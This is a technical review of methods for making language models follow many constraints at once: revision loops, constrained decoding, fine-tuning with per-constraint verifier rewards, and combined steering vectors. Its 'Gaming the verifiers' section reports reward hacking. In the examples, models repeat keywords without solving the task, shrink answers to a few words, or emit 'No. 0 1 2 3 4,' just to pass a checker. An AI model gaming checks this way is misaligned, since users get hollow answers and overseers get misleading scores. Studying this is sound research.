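Guo and colleagues compare the DVR scores with the higher scores of their own fine-tuned models and conclude that training on RECAST improves a model more than DVR does. They don't discuss DVR's lower scores compared with the plain models. With about 200 requests per level, the drop from 18.5% to 14.0% is only nine answers and could be chance, but the drop from 21.5% to 11.0% is 21 answers and probably isn't chance.

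This result is odd because a loop with accurate tools leaves correct answers unchanged, so it should either help or do nothing. Either DVR's first drafts were worse than the plain model's answers, or the loop damaged correct answers.

Worked examples from a different kind of task could make the first drafts worse. For example, short, simple answers in the examples could lead a model to write too little for a RECAST request with a minimum length.

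Damage from the loop seems at least as likely, because choosing the right tools for RECAST is hard. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where nearly every constraint had a matching tool, Llama 3.1 8B picked exactly the right set for only 62% of requests. Most RECAST constraints concern qualities such as tone and content, for which there may be no tool at all. The email about artisan breads, for example, should have "about four or five short paragraphs". If the model assigns that constraint to a sentence counter, the email will pass only if it has four or five sentences, and the model may delete one of the required phrases while revising. A tool that checks for "at least once" when the constraint says "once" would accept an email that RECAST's own program rejects.

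Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DVR performs worse when its tools make errors and that new kinds of constraint may have no tool. Guo and colleagues may also have run a different version of DVR, since they describe it as using only rule-based verifiers, while the original also has classifiers for topic and sentiment.

The scores of the first drafts would show which explanation is right. Without them, the RECAST result is weak evidence against checking and revising in general. It does suggest that developers need to check that DVR's tools fit the rules of a new test before using it there. A developer who already knows the rules can skip the riskiest step by connecting each rule to its verifier by hand.

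### Restricting the decoder

Constrained decoding prevents violations as the model writes. Before choosing each token, the software finds the tokens that would break a rule and sets their probability to zero. This can guarantee valid JSON, a fixed opening, or an answer without commas. It can also guarantee counts and endings if the software looks far enough ahead to keep a valid ending possible.

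Looking ahead becomes harder with several rules at once. For the bakery's notice, the program has to know how many words the text has so far (0 to 40), how many bullet points (0 to 3), whether "bread" has appeared, and how many of the 13 characters in "See you soon." are already in place. Even in this simplified version, the number of possible situations is

$$41\times 4\times 2\times 14 = 4{,}592$$

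The number of situations can be as large as the product of the numbers for each rule. A few counters are enough to track the current situation, but it is harder to determine which situations can still lead to a valid answer. For example, with three words left, the notice must begin its closing phrase immediately, and it is too late to add "bread". Some rules create far more situations. To ensure that no word occurs twice, the program has to remember every word used so far, and the number of possible sets of words is enormous.

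The guarantee doesn't extend to the quality of the text. If the model is about to write "Fresh bread, rolls and cakes" and the program blocks the comma, the model may write "Fresh bread rolls" instead, which changes the meaning. A hard word limit can also end the text before it has made its point. Because the program blocks one token at a time, the model may already have started a sentence that is hard to finish well under the restriction. Stating the rule in the prompt as well helps avoid this.

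Vasileva notes that constrained decoding could enforce format and keyword rules so that the model doesn't have to, but didn't test whether this helps the model follow the remaining rules. On the fitted curve for the fifteen models, going from eight constraints to five would raise the average joint rate from about 5% to 16%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the rules that are easiest to enforce this way, such as banned words, are often ones models already follow.

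## Fine-tuning on many constraints at once

If a model never manages to follow a rule, prompting and retries can't do much, but fine-tuning might help. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on RECAST-30K, then reinforcement learning with a verifier for each constraint, which they call RLVC.

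### Learning from sample answers

In SFT, the model sees a request x and a sample answer y, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of the sample more probable. It minimizes

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. Guo and colleagues went through the 29,939 examples three times.

This formula doesn't refer to any rule. If a sample answer has no commas, the model has to learn from many such examples that the request was the reason. It also learns to repeat any mistakes in the samples, and RECAST-30K probably contains many.

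A RECAST experiment shows how much the pairing of requests and answers matters. Guo and colleagues first trained models on the original data, where their published average was 27.0% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. Training on the new, longer requests with the original answers lowered it to 18.3% and 13.9%, respectively, while training on new requests with new answers raised it to 30.5% and 31.3%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the original answers and the new requests, which confuses the model. But the constraints came from those original answers, so the mismatch may have arisen when models rewrote the requests.

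Perfect answers to prompts with many constraints are scarce, which makes it hard to avoid teaching mistakes by training only on perfect answers. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. The best model met every constraint in 26% of its answers. Of all the perfect answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five.

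Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because it needs no sample answers. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and verifiers to compare it with DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval, and DPO reached 79.7%.

### One verifier per constraint

RLVC continues from the SFT model. For a request with n constraints, the reward is the share that the answer meets:

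$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,y,c_i)$$

Requests have 13.4 constraints on average, so each verdict determines about 7% of the reward. A language model supplies nearly two thirds of the verdicts, and programs supply the rest.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same request:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. The verifiers give each answer a reward R<sub>i</sub>.
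3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. The result is the answer's advantage, (R<sub>i</sub> − μ)/σ.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalizes drifting far from the starting model.

The reward formula merges all the verdicts into one number, although Guo and colleagues describe the reward as giving each constraint its own channel. Two answers that each meet 10 of 13 constraints get the same reward, whichever three they miss.

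### Average or all-or-nothing

A user who needs every rule obeyed might prefer to reward only perfect answers. Suppose a request has five rules and all 16 answers break at least one:

| Answers | Average reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that meet four rules | 0.8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight that meet three rules | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from this group. If it has a chance p of answering a request perfectly, the chance that all 16 answers fail is

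$$(1-p)^{16}$$

The chance that all 16 answers in a group fail is 3% when p, the chance that each answer succeeds, is 20%. It rises to 44% when p is 5% and 85% when p is 1%. After SFT, the RECAST models met every constraint in about 5% of test requests with 15 constraints. With that many constraints, at least 44% of groups would initially provide no training signal under an all-or-nothing reward, and probably more, because the successes cluster on easy requests. When exactly one of the 16 answers succeeds, though, it gets a large advantage of 3.9.

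The average reward has a different weakness. Suppose the fifth rule is an exact word count, and trying to meet it makes the model careless about the other four. If failures are independent, the two strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Word count met | Each other rule met | Average reward | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the word count | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Aim for it | 30% | 85% | 0.74 | 16% |

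Ignoring the word count earns a higher average reward, even though it never produces a perfect answer. Giving up a rule raises the average reward whenever the chance of meeting that rule (0.30 here) is smaller than the total loss on the other rules from trying to meet it (4 × 0.15 = 0.60).

Even if the rules don't interfere with each other, rewarding the average share of rules met and rewarding only perfect answers weight the rules differently. If four rules are each met 95% of the time and a fifth is met 30% of the time, raising any of these rates by one point adds the same amount to the average. But the rate of perfect answers rises 0.81 points if the improvement is on the hard rule and only 0.26 if it is on an easy one. Training on the average should therefore raise the per-constraint rate mainly through easy rules, and may produce answers that are nearly right but rarely perfect. Training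 on perfect answers alone should work for short lists of rules but stall on long ones.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows both failures in a toy task. A very small model had to assemble a program that labels multiples of 3 "Fizz", multiples of 11 "Buzz", and multiples of both "FizzBuzz". Verifiers checked the numbers from 1 to 60, where 33 is the only multiple of both. Partway through training on the average reward, the model's programs passed 98.07% of the checks but labelled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time. With the all-or-nothing reward, none of five runs reached a 90% chance of a perfect program within 512,000 attempts.

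The difference nearly disappeared when they trained Qwen3 4B, a language model, on prompts with one to five constraints that a program could check. The table gives joint rates in percent, by number of constraints.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 29.9 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 90.7 | 65.9 | 45.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Average reward | 90.1 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
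| POLPO | 92.1 | 69.7 | 54.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward probably kept up because about half the training prompts had only one or two constraints. The model often answered those perfectly, and what it learned from them seems to have carried over to prompts with more constraints.

Both rewards improved compliance with single constraints more than with long lists. The pass rate for single constraints rose from 56% to 90%. If the model met each of five constraints 90% of the time and failures were independent, it would meet all five 59% of the time, but the observed rate was 20%. Under the same independence assumption, the joint rates at five constraints imply that the pass rate per constraint rose from about 52% to 73%. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ between list lengths.

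POLPO, the method Yamashita and colleagues propose, compares answers check by check instead of adding up the verdicts. It ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more. An answer that meets rules 1 and 2 beats one that meets only rule 1, but neither can be ranked against an answer that meets only rule 3. The model therefore isn't rewarded for meeting an easy rule in place of a hard one, and it can still learn from a group with no perfect answer. But POLPO gives no signal if no answer in the group beats another.

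They also tested a case where one requirement is much harder than the others by asking Qwen3 0.6B to solve mathematics problems under one to three constraints. The reward counted a correct solution as one more check. With reasoning turned off, the average reward led to more answers that met all the constraints than the all-or-nothing reward did (76.0% against 55.7%), but fewer correct solutions (27.1% against 31.4%), which is the predicted shift towards the easier requirements. The share of answers that were correct and met all the constraints was almost the same, at 19.3% and 20.2%. With reasoning turned on, the average reward did better on all three measures, so the all-or-nothing reward isn't a reliable remedy.

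Other recent work tries to fix one weakness or the other:

- *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) pays more for rules that few answers in the group meet. If 14 answers out of 16 avoid commas and two hit the word count, avoiding commas earns 0.125 and hitting the word count earns 0.875. Rare pairs of rules earn extra too.
- *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) takes a partly successful answer and deletes the unmet constraints from the request, which turns the answer into a perfect one for an easier request.
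- *MDP-GRPO* (2026) samples answers at different levels of randomness, so that fewer groups end up with identical rewards. It raised both joint and per-constraint rates for models with two and three billion parameters.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, also applies the all-or-nothing reward to 14,000 synthetic prompts, each with several program-checked constraints, and to conversations in which instructions carry over from one turn to the next.

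### What training on RECAST achieved

The best measure of the two RECAST stages is OSR, the share of answers that meet every constraint of both kinds. The table shows OSR as a percentage at the four test levels. The Instruct models are the developers' instruction-tuned versions, which were trained on far more data.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
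| Qwen2.5 7B with RECAST SFT | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with RLVC | 16.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RECAST SFT | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLVC | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

With about 200 requests per level, most differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, so it helps to pool the three levels with longer lists. On these, Qwen produced 25 perfect answers as the Instruct version, 48 after SFT and 48 after RLVC. Llama produced 32, 36 and 53, in the same order. Training on RECAST therefore seems to help with long lists, but with five constraints it helped Llama only slightly and hurt Qwen.

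Guo and colleagues write that the RLVC models consistently outperform the SFT ones. RLVC did better on their published average, but it had the lower OSR in three of the eight comparisons.

Their training log fits the prediction that a model trained on an average reward learns easy constraints first. The reward from model-judged constraints rose over the first 100 steps and then fell back. The share of answers that met all the rule-based constraints stayed between 5% and 6% until step 150, then jumped to 10.9% at step 200, the last step. This late improvement may be partly luck, because the rule-based reward fell over the same 50 steps. The logged rates also closely match Qwen's scores at the hardest test level, where such a jump is only about ten answers.

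Because the test requests come from RECAST-30K itself, results on other tests are more informative. For those, the baselines are the same base models trained on Tülu 3 Persona IF, the collection from which RECAST was built. GPQA tests graduate-level science knowledge, and MuSR tests reasoning about long stories. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | IFEval | FollowBench | GPQA | MuSR |
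|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original Tülu data | 73.9 | 55.4 | 28.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama, RECAST SFT | 76.3 | 57.1 | 26.8 | 37.4 |
| Llama, RLVC | 77.4 | 61.8 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, original Tülu data | 73.9 | 56.9 | 31.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen, RECAST SFT | 73.4 | 59.6 | 30.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen, RLVC | 74.0 | 63.2 | 29.8 | 46.9 |

On IFEval, Llama scored 3.5 points higher after RECAST training than after training on the original data, while Qwen gained almost nothing. Pyatkin and colleagues measured 74.7% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so RECAST training doesn't seem to have put Qwen ahead of that model on short lists of rules. On FollowBench, each model gained about 6 points.

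Guo and colleagues conclude that RECAST training preserves general abilities. The evidence is weak because the comparison omits scores for the untrained base models and the Instruct versions. GPQA is also too hard to be a useful test for models of this size, since guessing among its four options gives 25%. SFT lowered all four GPQA and MuSR scores compared with training on the original data, and RLVC recovered most of the loss.

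Further experiments limited the training requests to at most 5, 10 or 15 constraints. Each model did best at the test level closest to its training limit, while the model trained on the full dataset was competitive at every level. This may explain Qwen's loss at five constraints, because 79% of the requests in the full dataset have at least ten.

Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on only rule-based or only model-based constraints. Each model still beat the one trained on the original Tülu data when tested on the other family of constraints. Training on both families worked best. They take this as evidence of a general skill in following constraints, though possible overlap between training and test requests could produce the same pattern.

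### Rules that were not in the training data

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models learn to follow rules in general or only the ones they were trained on. It has 58 new rule types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. For training, they attached rules to ordinary requests, using IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. They summed the reward over the rules, which works like averaging it.

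An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The skill therefore transfers to the new rules in IFBench, but the model remains much better at the familiar ones in IFEval. Within IFBench, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on rules about words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting rules.

Pyatkin and colleagues got better results by training on prompts with up to five or six rules than by stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three rules and IFBench prompts at most two. In RECAST, models did best on prompts with the same number of rules as those they had trained on. The two findings are compatible because Pyatkin and colleagues mixed short lists of rules with long ones, whereas RECAST-30K has few short lists.

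How well a model follows a rule after training depends on the values it was trained on as well as the type of rule. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well or better. When Pyatkin and colleagues removed categories of rules from training, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword rules and barely changed without format rules. The format result is weak evidence of transfer, since the model already met 94% of the format rules before training.

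*VerIF* (2025) supports the idea that the two families of constraints help each other. It uses both programs and a language model as verifiers during training. Without the language model, its IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 74.7%, even though IFEval contains only rules that programs check.

### Gaming the verifiers

A verifier for "include the word 'shoulder'" accepts nonsense as long as it contains the word. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a trained model had to solve a problem about flower prices in at least 972 words, using certain words and highlighting at least six sections. It wrote the required words in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

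An all-or-nothing reward doesn't prevent a model from learning to score well with very short answers. *LIFT* (2026) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5 7B received a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of answers had high scores and fewer than 30 words. One answered a request for nested quotation marks with little more than numbers and quotation marks.

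In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) evaluated five small models trained on the average reward. Constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell most for rules about words, the category where Pyatkin and colleagues' model had improved most, so part of that improvement may have come from answers with very little content.

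Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a strict rule limits what an answer can contain. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the models already satisfied the constraints before training, so the constraints alone can't explain the loss.

The same pattern appears in released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the verifier.

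The remedies so far lose much of the gain. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus for answers that a separate reward model rated highly and a penalty for the rest. This brought general answer quality almost back to its starting level, but the IFBench score was 30%, compared with 44.6% without the change.

Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF, which uses the model before training to measure how probable an answer would be if the request had no constraints. A list of bold keywords, for example, would be very improbable. Answers get a bonus if their probability lies between those of two reference answers from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. Answers above this range get no reward at all, because an earlier version that simply rewarded high probability taught the model to repeat itself. CALIF kept quality at 4.6 and raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, a gain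 less than half that of ordinary training. It also improved 40 of 45 scores on three broader tests of instruction following, while ordinary training improved only 14.

RLVC has some built-in protection against reward hacking, because a string of keywords would fail most of RECAST's model-judged constraints on topic, style and helpfulness. Guo and colleagues argue that rising scores on these constraints show there was no reward hacking. But a language model assigns those scores in both training and testing, so they would also rise if the trained model had learned to exploit the judge. Ratings from people, or from a judge not used in training, would be a better check.

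## Steering vectors and what happens when several are combined

A developer can turn a steering vector on for some answers and leave it off for others, so one user can get short answers while the next gets the model's usual ones. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes how the model answers every request.

Each layer of a language model takes in a vector for every token, adds its own result and passes the sum on. To build a steering vector for "all capitals", researchers take N ordinary requests x<sub>i</sub> and write a second version x<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> of each that also contains the rule. The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer for the last token of the request. The steering vector is the average difference:

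$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i^{+})-h(x_i)\bigr)$$

The two versions of a request share a topic, so most of what remains after subtraction and averaging comes from the rule. When the model answers a new request, the software changes the activation at that layer to

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the property. Researchers often call this contrastive activation addition, or CAA.

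### Format, length and single words

Most early work on steering vectors dealt with broad qualities such as sentiment or honesty. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) applied steering vectors to rules that a program can check. It used requests from IFEval and four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

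For format rules, they scaled the vector to length 1, written u, and calculated a new strength for every token:

$$\alpha=\bar z-h\cdot u$$

Here z̄ is the average position along u of activations from requests that contain the rule. If that average is 12 and the current token's activation is at 5, the software adds 7; if the activation is already at 12, it adds nothing.

Without the rule in the prompt, the models met it about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the rule in the prompt and no steering, they met it 60% to 90% of the time. The vectors therefore carry information about the rules, but much less than a written instruction does. Adding steering to the written rule gave a noticeable gain in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's was statistically significant.

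Letter case was an exception. Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma followed rules about capitals and lowercase more often with steering alone than with a written instruction alone.

### What a fixed direction can express

A steering vector suits a rule such as writing in all capitals because the same preference applies at every token. Steering can still make the text worse. In one example, Phi-3 was steered to write a story in capitals and repeated the same few sentences about a character's redemption. The quality score GPT-4o gave the answer fell from 1 to 0.4.

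Banning a word is harder, since a general vector for "avoid a word" doesn't specify which word. Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each word from 20 requests. They first used instructions to avoid the word, but the resulting vectors often made it more likely, probably because such instructions have to mention it. They then built vectors for including the word and subtracted those. In tests without a written ban, this significantly reduced the word's use in both models.

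Word-specific vectors thus address the objection that one direction is too general, but each word needs its own vector. For this rule, constrained decoding is simpler and can guarantee the result.

An exact closing phrase exposes a problem with averaging. Suppose the activation difference for phrase i is g + d<sub>i</sub>, where g is common to all closing rules and d<sub>i</sub> depends on the phrase. The average is

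$$v=g+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

The phrase-specific parts point in different directions and largely cancel, leaving a vector for ending with some set phrase rather than a particular one. In the test without written rules, steering did not improve compliance with closing phrases in any of the four models, at any layer Stolfo and colleagues tried.

A vector built only for "See you soon." would keep what is specific to that phrase, but it would push the model towards the phrase from the first token. Varying the steering strength by token could delay this until the end of the response, but the model would still have to produce three different words in the right order from a single direction.

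For length, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from requests with and without phrases such as "Be concise". They then asked Phi-3 for a movie plot at five strengths:

| Strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |
| Sentences | 15 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

For this request, a strength between 20 and 40 might give about 50 words. Another request would probably need a different strength, so steering is a poor way to hit an exact count. It is better suited to upper limits. Adding the conciseness vector at strength 20 significantly improved compliance with every written limit from one to five sentences.

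A fixed steering vector might help a model meet an exact count by activating whatever counting ability the model has. The vector applies the same push at word 10 and word 49, but a written instruction also stays the same throughout the answer. In both cases, the model's later layers can still use the text so far. Stolfo and colleagues found some support for this idea with vectors for exact sentence counts. Using these vectors alongside the written rule significantly improved compliance for four of the five counts from one to five.

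The experiments didn't test an exact count of 50 words. Models often miss such targets even when given a written rule, so they would probably also miss them when steered with a vector that activates the same ability.

### The geometry of addition

The simplest way to steer towards several properties is to add their vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and θ<sub>ij</sub> is the angle between vectors i and j, the total push along vector i is

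$$\alpha_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Suppose two steering vectors have a cosine of −0.5 and each has strength 1. The push along each is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so each loses half its effect. Doubling both strengths restores the full push, but the activation now moves a distance of 2. Two vectors at right angles would produce the same push with a distance of only 1.41.

Orthogonal vectors don't weaken each other, but their combined length still grows. Ten of them at strength 1 move the activation by

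$$\sqrt{1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$$

times the length of one vector. A shift that large can take the activation outside the range the model normally produces, and the text may become repetitive or meaningless. Averaging the ten vectors avoids the large shift but leaves each property with a tenth of its push. Scaling the sum back to length 1 leaves each with about a third.

Real vectors also differ in length. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, the longest personality-trait vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. Cosines between tone vectors ranged from −0.45 for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic. If a vector of length 1 were added to one of length 2.8 at a cosine of −0.45, the push along the shorter one would be 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, so the sum would push the model away from the shorter vector's property,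 even though the user asked for it.

These calculations describe movement in activation space, and later layers can strengthen or weaken its effect on the text. Rules can also interfere with each other in the text even when their vectors are orthogonal. For example, requiring a list of words can make it harder to avoid commas.

### Plain addition at separate layers

Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it had worked best by itself, instead of combining the vectors into a single sum. In Phi-3, they paired format rules with length limits, and a lowercase rule with a ban on a word. Compliance with both rules rose in each test, but the gain was statistically significant only in the lowercase test when the prompt didn't state the rules.

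They reported the two compliance rates separately, so the results don't reveal how often an answer met both rules.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that plain addition looks unreliable mainly because researchers use poor combinations of layer and strength. They tried four layers and five strengths per property in four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and conciseness vectors in middle layers. Language steering almost always failed at the latest layer tested, regardless of strength.

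Adding a language vector and a conciseness vector, each at its own best layer, steered both properties at once without further training. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal but overlapped more in later layers, where combining them was less reliable.

A classifier checked the language, and conciseness was the percentage by which the answer became shorter, so there was no word limit to meet. This matters because an inadequate answer can count as concise. In one example that Kang and colleagues present as successful, Llama 3.1 8B had to explain how vaccination protects people and communities, and what herd immunity is. It wrote one short line of ungrammatical German that didn't mention herd immunity.

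### A classifier in place of separate vectors

Other researchers have replaced the plain sum. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, propose K-Steering, which uses a single small neural network for all the properties:

1. Researchers collect activations from texts with known tones or debating styles.
2. They train the network to recognize the style from the activation, with one output score per style.
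3. While the language model writes, the software computes the gradient, which shows how small changes to the current activation would change those scores.
4. It moves the activation in the direction that raises the average score of the wanted styles and lowers that of any unwanted ones.

If L is the average unwanted score minus the average wanted score, the update is

$$h'=h-\alpha\nabla L(h)$$

The network isn't linear, so the direction depends on the current activation. The software can repeat the step several times with a smaller α each time.

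Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with averaged steering vectors, scoring both with a separate classifier at the model's last layer. For one tone in OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised the probability of the wanted tone by 0.37 and the ordinary vector raised it by 0.11. For three tones, the increases were only 0.09 and 0.04. They write that K-Steering beat averaging in every model, but in their own results for two tones in Mistral 7B, averaging did better, 0.12 to 0.09.

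A language model also judged the text in 15 cases where the classifier had found large differences. Its judgments matched the classifier's in 10. With three styles at once, it chose the averaged vectors in three cases out of five, so the evidence that K-Steering helps with larger combinations is weak.

### Rotating the activation

ORBIT keeps separate directions but rotates part of the activation instead of adding to it. It needs no training beyond extracting the directions:

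1. Each property gets a plane. One axis is the usual steering vector, and the other is the main way in which individual examples differ from it.
2. The software merges these planes into one shared subspace with orthogonal axes.
3. For each token, it checks whether the activation points away from any wanted property. Properties that already point the right way get no correction.
4. It combines the directions that need correction, giving more weight to those with larger errors, and rotates the activation's part in the subspace to point that way.
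5. It puts the rotated part back together with the rest of the activation, which it hasn't changed.

Suppose two properties have orthogonal vectors and the activation's position along them is (−3, −4). If the weights are 3 and 4, the rotation changes this part of the activation to (3, 4) and keeps its length at 5. An optional push after the rotation helps when the activation has only a small component in the subspace spanned by the vectors.

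The rotation prevents the length from growing, but it doesn't remove conflicts between directions. If two equally weighted vectors have a cosine of −0.5, the target lies 60 degrees from each, so only half of the rotated length lies along each property's vector.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on tones and on traits such as humour and empathy, using GPT-4o mini to score each from 0 to 10. For three traits at once in Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 1.92 without steering, 2.33 with summed vectors and 3.75 with ORBIT. For three tones, ORBIT scored higher than summed vectors in that model but slightly lower in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

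ORBIT improved all the properties together more consistently than summed vectors. On a measure that is positive only if every property improves, ORBIT's average was positive in every setting. Summed vectors had negative averages for three tones in all three models.

### Clipping and orthogonalizing

A strength of 1 can have a large effect with one vector and almost none with another. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, first find the range of strengths in which each vector has a steady effect. For a vector that encourages power-seeking, the effect levelled off below −0.6 and began to reverse above 0.5. They limit the strength to this range and relabel its endpoints −1 and 1.

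Next, they choose where the activation should end up along the vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. At full strength, with a vector u of length 1 and ā as the average activation of examples that show the trait, this gives

$$h'=h+\bigl((\bar a-h)\cdot u\bigr)u$$

They present this as a new approach, but at full strength it is the same formula that Stolfo and colleagues used for format rules.

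The order of these moves matters when the vectors overlap. Suppose an activation starts at 0 along two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the target is 1 along each. Setting its position along the first vector to 1 also moves it to 0.8 along the second. Adding the missing 0.2 along the second then raises its position along the first to 1.16.

To avoid this, Ogasawara and colleagues switch to coordinates in which each steering vector has its own axis. They set the coordinates they want to change, then convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Changing one coordinate doesn't affect the others, so the order of the changes no longer matters. In the original space, however, changing coordinate j still moves the activation along vector j, and any overlap between the vectors remains.

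The tests used multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems, mostly with Llama 2 7B. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as the strength of another changed. For pairs with strongly overlapping vectors, the average variation fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with the full method.

Most of this improvement comes from setting positions. Without the new coordinates, the variation was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the one set second. Orthogonalizing makes the variation equal across the two traits but doesn't lower its average.

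### Gates trained together

A gate is a small formula that decides how strongly to apply a vector at each token. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use one gate for each property at each layer:

$$\alpha=w\cdot h+b,\qquad h'=h+\alpha d$$

The direction d is an ordinary steering vector of length 1 and stays fixed. Training adjusts only w and b, in two stages. The first stage trains each property's gates separately on sample answers that show that property. The second trains the gates for a combination together, with all the steering switched on, using answers that show every wanted property, so each gate can adapt to the changes that the others make.

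The experiments used nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each test paired one output language with one behaviour, such as formality, humour or truthfulness. The score combines success on the language, success on the behaviour and the relevance of the answer, and is low if any of the three is low.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
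| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Summed vectors, constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Joint training accounts for the difference of almost 18 points between the two kinds of gates. The low score for summed vectors doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' findings, because here the software added every vector at all layers with the same strength. Gurgurov worked on both studies.

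The gates also lowered scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests less than constant strengths did. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates for two properties, and 41.6% with constant strengths.

The main drawback is that Gurgurov and colleagues train a new set of gates for each combination. With 20 possible rules, covering every pair would take 190 sets of gates, and covering every group of five would take 15,504. Their results also don't show whether gates help with counts or required phrases, because language was the only rule-based property they tested, and language models judged most of the others.

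### Learned tokens and a token for "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) avoid training for each combination of rules and test rules that programs can check. These rules set the language, word-count range, letter case or number of sentences.

A steering token is a learned vector that the software places after the request, as if it were another word. The model's weights stay fixed. For each rule, training makes the model's predictions with the token as close as possible to its predictions with the written rule:

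$$\min\;\text{KL}\bigl(P(y\mid x,\text{written rule})\,\|\,P(y\mid x,\text{token})\bigr)$$

The researchers freeze the trained rule tokens and train another token, which stands for "and", on pairs of rules. A penalty keeps the "and" token orthogonal to the rule tokens so that it can't simply copy one of them. To request Spanish in 10 to 50 words, the software adds the Spanish token, the "and" token and the length token.

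They compared this with several alternatives, including these three. Prompting puts the rules in the request as text. The steering baseline adds CAA vectors at one layer. The LoRA baseline trains a small set of extra weights for each rule. To combine rules, it randomly drops some of these weights and averages the rest. The table gives joint rates for Qwen3 8B as percentages. "New" combinations include at least one rule that was not used to train the "and" token.

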